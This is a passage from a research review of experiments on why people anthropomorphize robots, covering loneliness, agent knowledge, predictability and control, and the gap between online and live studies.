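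Eyssel and Reich induced loneliness in participants, so the result is more than a correlation. The paper is only two pages long, and its abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little idea of its strength.

Loneliness might also raise the ratings without any wish for company. Thinking about being alone involves thinking about other people, which makes knowledge about humans easier to call to mind. The experiment would then be another test of elicited agent knowledge. But *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* notes that reminding people of their social connections can reduce anthropomorphism. If accessible knowledge were all that mattered, the reminder should increase it, because thinking about close friends brings humans to mind as much as missing them does. A wish for company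 explains the drop better, because people who feel connected have less need of a robot's company.

Bad mood is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Loneliness is unpleasant, and people who feel bad for any reason may respond more strongly to a friendly cartoon face. A comparison with participants who were sad or frightened, but not lonely, would help. Separate ratings of supportive traits would also help, since these should rise most if participants wanted company, but the abstract reports only that anthropomorphism rose.

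According to the 2007 theory, both temporary and chronic loneliness should affect how human a robot seems. In the bachelor's thesis *My dear robot*, Chapman (2015) found that induced loneliness made robots seem more human but could not confirm the same for chronic loneliness.

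## Later tests of the same ideas, 2015 to 2026

Of the three factors, loneliness has the clearest later replication, although it involved gadgets, not robots. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz and colleagues (2016) repeated the 2008 test of whether lonelier people attribute more human traits to gadgets such as an alarm clock that runs away, and found the same association in a larger sample of 178 people. That sample size gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly modest correlation of .21.

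Bartz and colleagues also found that people anthropomorphized less after being reminded of a close, supportive relationship, the counterpart of Eyssel and Reich's result with Flobi. Mood could explain this result too. Comparing that reminder with one of something equally pleasant but solitary, such as a good walk, would help rule out mood.

Loneliness may not be the best measure of sociality motivation. Bartz and colleagues found that attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. People with this trait long for closeness, fear abandonment and watch closely for social cues, even when surrounded by friends. The researchers interpret this as evidence that people who anthropomorphize are actively searching for connection. But people who are always alert to social cues may also think of humans more readily, so the trait may partly reflect elicited agent knowledge.

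The distinction may help explain why Chapman could not confirm that chronic loneliness affects how much people see robots as human. A loneliness questionnaire measures feelings of isolation, but some people who have felt isolated for years may have stopped looking for company.

### A tall machine and a small humanoid

The later evidence on agent knowledge is harder to reconcile with the theory. A humanlike shape should bring knowledge about humans to mind, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* calls such a shape a powerful way to do this. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* and found the opposite in their main comparison.

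Ninety-nine American undergraduates watched a video, about three and a half minutes long, in which a student talked with a robot about what it could do and then about college football. Half saw NAO, and the rest saw PeopleBot, a machine about five feet tall with no human shape apart from grippers that suggested arms. Both robots followed the same script in the same voice, and NAO stood on a table so that the two heads were at about the same height.

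Participants then ranked 14 adjectives by how well they fit the robot. Seven were human traits, such as thoughtful, devious and jealous, and seven described behavior, such as agile, energetic and muscular. The human traits ranked higher for PeopleBot than for NAO (F(1, 91) = 5.78, p = .02).

Crowell and colleagues suggest that size was responsible. NAO is less than two feet tall, and participants may have seen it as a toy. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and testing it would require a humanoid robot as tall as PeopleBot.

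The ranking task could also explain the result. The ranks from 1 to 14 always add up to 105, so whenever a behavioral adjective moves up, a human trait has to move down. A participant who put "agile" and "energetic" near the top because NAO has arms and legs had to put "considerate" lower, even if NAO seemed considerate. Crowell and colleagues tested the two kinds of adjective separately and got nearly identical F values, 5.78 and 5.76, as one would expect when a rise in one set of ranks means an equal fall in the other.

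The results differed on measures that let participants judge each quality by itself. Participants rated NAO as more expressive than PeopleBot, that is, better at communicating emotion or friendliness (p = .03). They also marked a list of adjectives as true or false of the robot. The paper's discussion describes this checklist as favoring PeopleBot too, but the reported analysis of the human adjectives shows no significant effect of appearance. The case against humanlike looks therefore rests on a single ranking task, which is probably not enough to overturn the theory.

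Comparing two robots is also difficult because they differ in many ways at once. In Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, each participant read about one of six agents, five robots and a human, chosen to vary in human-likeness. With six agents, a result is less likely to depend on one robot's height. The experiment tests a related prediction about "phantom costs", the hidden motives and risks that people suspect when someone makes an unreasonably generous offer without explaining it. Earlier research had found that people also suspect phantom costs when NAO makes the offer, though less than when a human does. An ulterior motive is an intention, so people apparently attribute some intention even to a small plastic robot when its behavior makes no sense otherwise.

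### Who is controlling the robot?

Crowell and colleagues also varied who participants thought controlled the robot. Before the video, an experimenter told some of them that the robot had artificial intelligence and acted on its own, and told the rest that a person in another room was controlling it. The researchers expected the robot to seem more human when participants thought it acted on its own, because people can explain a remote-controlled robot's actions without imagining a mind inside it.

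Participants instead marked more of the human social adjectives as true of the remote-controlled robot (F(1, 91) = 5.30, p = .02). These included "rude" and "cold" as well as "friendly" and "polite", so participants weren't just expressing a preference for that robot. The difference for personality adjectives was similar but not statistically significant.

Crowell and colleagues think participants may have been describing the operator. A remote-controlled robot works somewhat like a telephone, and people who hear a rude voice on the telephone think the caller is rude. Research on virtual agents fits this explanation. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, cite several studies in which people attributed more mind to an agent when they thought a human controlled it.

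If participants did have the operator in mind, they weren't anthropomorphizing, since the operator is human. The result would then not count against the theory, but it would expose a problem with the questionnaires, which record that a participant chose "friendly" but not whom the participant meant. Crowell and colleagues add that people may also be thinking of whoever built or programmed the robot. That could have happened with Armin and Arman, since the German students read where each robot had been developed. Some of the warmth they saw in Armin may have been meant for its makers.

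Autonomy also matters for effectance. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (2019) describes how unpredictable behavior might make a robot seem autonomous, a human characteristic, and so lead people to attribute other human characteristics to it. If so, a robot that moves out of time with a person should seem more human than one that moves in time. The theory's cognitive factor could suggest the opposite, because a robot that moves in time with a person is more similar to that person.

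On this account, an unpredictable robot seems human because an observer notices that it shares a feature with people, whether or not the observer wants to predict it. The Crowell experiment gives the idea little support, because describing a robot as autonomous did not make it seem more human than a robot under human control. However, a robot following a fixed program would have been a fairer comparison, because it would lack autonomy without a person controlling it.

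### Unpredictable or out of control?

Most experiments on effectance have made a robot or gadget harder to predict and harder to control at the same time. One reason is that Waytz's definition of effectance includes control, predictability and understanding, so an erratic robot seems a good way to arouse the motive, whichever of the three people care about.

Predictability and control are also hard to separate in practice. To control a device, people need to know how it will respond to a command, so random responses take away control as well, as when a computer crashes without warning. But a passenger can predict when a punctual train will arrive without controlling it. An owner could also control a robot fairly well without being able to predict it, if it wandered a room at random but stopped whenever told to. Combining the two variables gives four robots.

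| | Obeys commands | Ignores commands |
|---|---|---|
| Regular movement | Follows a fixed route and stops when told | Follows a fixed route whatever anyone says |
| Irregular movement | Wanders at random but stops when told | Wanders at random whatever anyone says |

If people see a robot as human because they want to predict it, they should give higher ratings to both robots that move irregularly. If they do so because they want control, they should give higher ratings to both robots that ignore commands. A study that compares only the obedient robot on a fixed route with the disobedient one that wanders would get the same result either way.

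Mubin and Bartneck's LEGO game came close to separating predictability from control, because the robot that always got one command backwards was predictable but disobedient. Players who noticed the pattern still had a good deal of control, though, since they could say the opposite of what they wanted. They couldn't do this with the robots that made random mistakes.

The psychologist Dayle David wrote a doctoral thesis that, according to its title, examines whether anthropomorphism is "a strategy for compensating for a lack of control" in the case of social robots, and also considers the robots' acceptability. The thesis won one of France's national open-science prizes in 2024, and Université Côte d'Azur (2025) reports that its experimental data are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. David has also studied unpredictability and uncontrollability in robots with Nicolas Spatola.

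The idea of compensation leads to a different prediction about when anthropomorphism should stop. Suppose a robot keeps driving into the kitchen, and an engineer explains that it is following a magnetic strip in the floor. The owner can now predict the robot perfectly, so an owner who saw it as stubborn only in order to predict it no longer has a reason to. But the owner still can't keep it out of the kitchen. If the impression came from a wish for control, the robot should keep seeming stubborn until the owner can turn it off.

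The distinction between predictability and control also affects how researchers can interpret findings about desire for control, a personality trait. In the 2008 study, viewers could not control either dog in the video, so the less predictable dog was not obviously less controllable. If the trait matters because of control itself, its effect might be clearer with a machine that sometimes obeys.

Crowell and colleagues measured desire for control, loneliness and need for cognition in all 99 students before the video, but used the scores only to check that their groups were alike. The men scored higher on desire for control than the women (p = .019), and there were no other significant differences between the groups on these traits. They don't report whether students who scored high on any of the traits saw the robots as more human.

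Such a correlation would need to be interpreted carefully. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2023), in *The Phenotypes of Anthropomorphism and the Link to Personality Traits*, propose that one form of anthropomorphism, which they call imaginative, is partly an individual tendency related to personality. A person with a strong tendency of this kind might humanize every robot, even one that is easy to predict and control.

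### When a robot signals its next move

Researchers can also make a robot easier to predict. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), 42 people worked with a robot arm. One group saw eyes on the robot that indicated where the arm would move next, a second saw arrows that did the same, and a third saw no cue. If unpredictability makes a robot seem more human, the group without a cue should have rated the robot as most human.

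Neither eyes nor arrows made the robot look significantly more human. On a scale from 0 to 100, its appearance was rated 12.4 for human likeness with eyes, 9.5 with arrows and 8.9 with no cue. Ratings of how much mind the robot had did not differ significantly either. The arrows provide the cleaner comparison because eyes make a robot both more predictable and more humanlike, and these two changes could cancel out.

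This is weak evidence against effectance, though. Of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows, 20 said they never or only sometimes used them to predict the arm's target, so the robot may have been hardly more predictable to them than to the third group. Each group also had only 14 people, so a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The researchers included the ratings as checks for an experiment on attention, and they would have needed a much bigger sample to test the theory.

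Work on voice assistants has mostly examined whether anthropomorphism satisfies the motives, rather than whether the motives cause it. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2022) treats effectance and sociality as needs that anthropomorphism satisfies, and uses how competent people feel with their assistant to represent satisfied effectance. Like the 2010 film experiment, it examines what happens after people humanize a thing, so it doesn't test whether uncertainty led them to do so.

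### From the screen to a live robot

Almost all of the Bielefeld experiments with known results used pictures, text or video. Wallkötter and colleagues, who ran two experiments online and then combined them in a third with a live robot, give some reason to worry about this. Their work is not a replication of the 2011 study, since they varied neither predictability nor anticipated interaction, but their first experiment used much the same format.

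In that experiment, 77 people saw a picture of NAO with one of two descriptions. The researchers intended both descriptions to convey the same facts, but one suggested that NAO had more of a mind. In the second experiment, 62 other people watched videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between poles. A "social" NAO waved, nodded, looked at the player and talked about what "we" were doing. A "non-social" NAO looked only at the game and repeated the same phrases.

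In the third experiment, 99 people in Uppsala read one of the two descriptions and then played the game with either the social or the non-social NAO. Each session took about 25 minutes. In all three experiments, participants rated NAO's mental capacities on a five-point scale. The average ratings are below.

| What varied | Online | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Description: less mind / more mind | 2.14 / 2.79 | 2.31 / 2.50 |
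| Behavior: non-social / social | 1.79 / 2.39 | 2.31 / 2.50 |

Both online differences were significant and fairly large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. Both live differences were less than a third as big in raw points, and neither the description nor the behavior had a significant effect in the live setting.

The description may still have a moderate effect in front of a real robot, since the published averages and spreads are compatible with a live effect anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5 points. When Wallkötter and colleagues pooled their data and tested directly whether the effects were smaller in the live setting, they got p = .069 for the description and p = .107 for the behavior. Neither passes the conventional threshold, so the data don't establish that the live setting weakened the effects.

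Besides having the robot present, the live experiment lasted about five times as long as the others, took place in a laboratory, and recruited people at a university instead of through an online work platform. Of the 232 people who completed the second experiment, 170 failed an attention check, so the 62 who remained were unusually attentive. The puzzle may also have distracted the live players from the robot, but Wallkötter and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, partly because participants read the description before the game began.

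They suggest that a live encounter gives people more to judge the robot by, perhaps including a sense of being on the same team, so a description read beforehand has less influence. There may have been a similar effect within the live experiment, where the description made a difference of 0.33 points for people who played with the non-social robot and only 0.07 for those who played with the social one, although this pattern was not significant either.

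If live effects are this small, studying them will require many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.76 standard deviations, like that of the description online, a study needs roughly 28 people per group. For the live difference of about 0.24 standard deviations, it would need roughly 270 per group. The Flobi voice experiment had 58 people altogether.

The timing of the ratings complicates the comparison with the 2011 experiment. Eyssel and colleagues studied how people see a robot they expect to meet, when they may have only a picture and a description to go on. Wallkötter and colleagues collected ratings after the game, when players had just spent several minutes learning what NAO would do. Under the 2007 theory, effectance motivation should have weakened by then. An unpredictable robot could therefore seem quite human to someone before the meeting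 and much less so afterward. Testing this would require ratings at both times.
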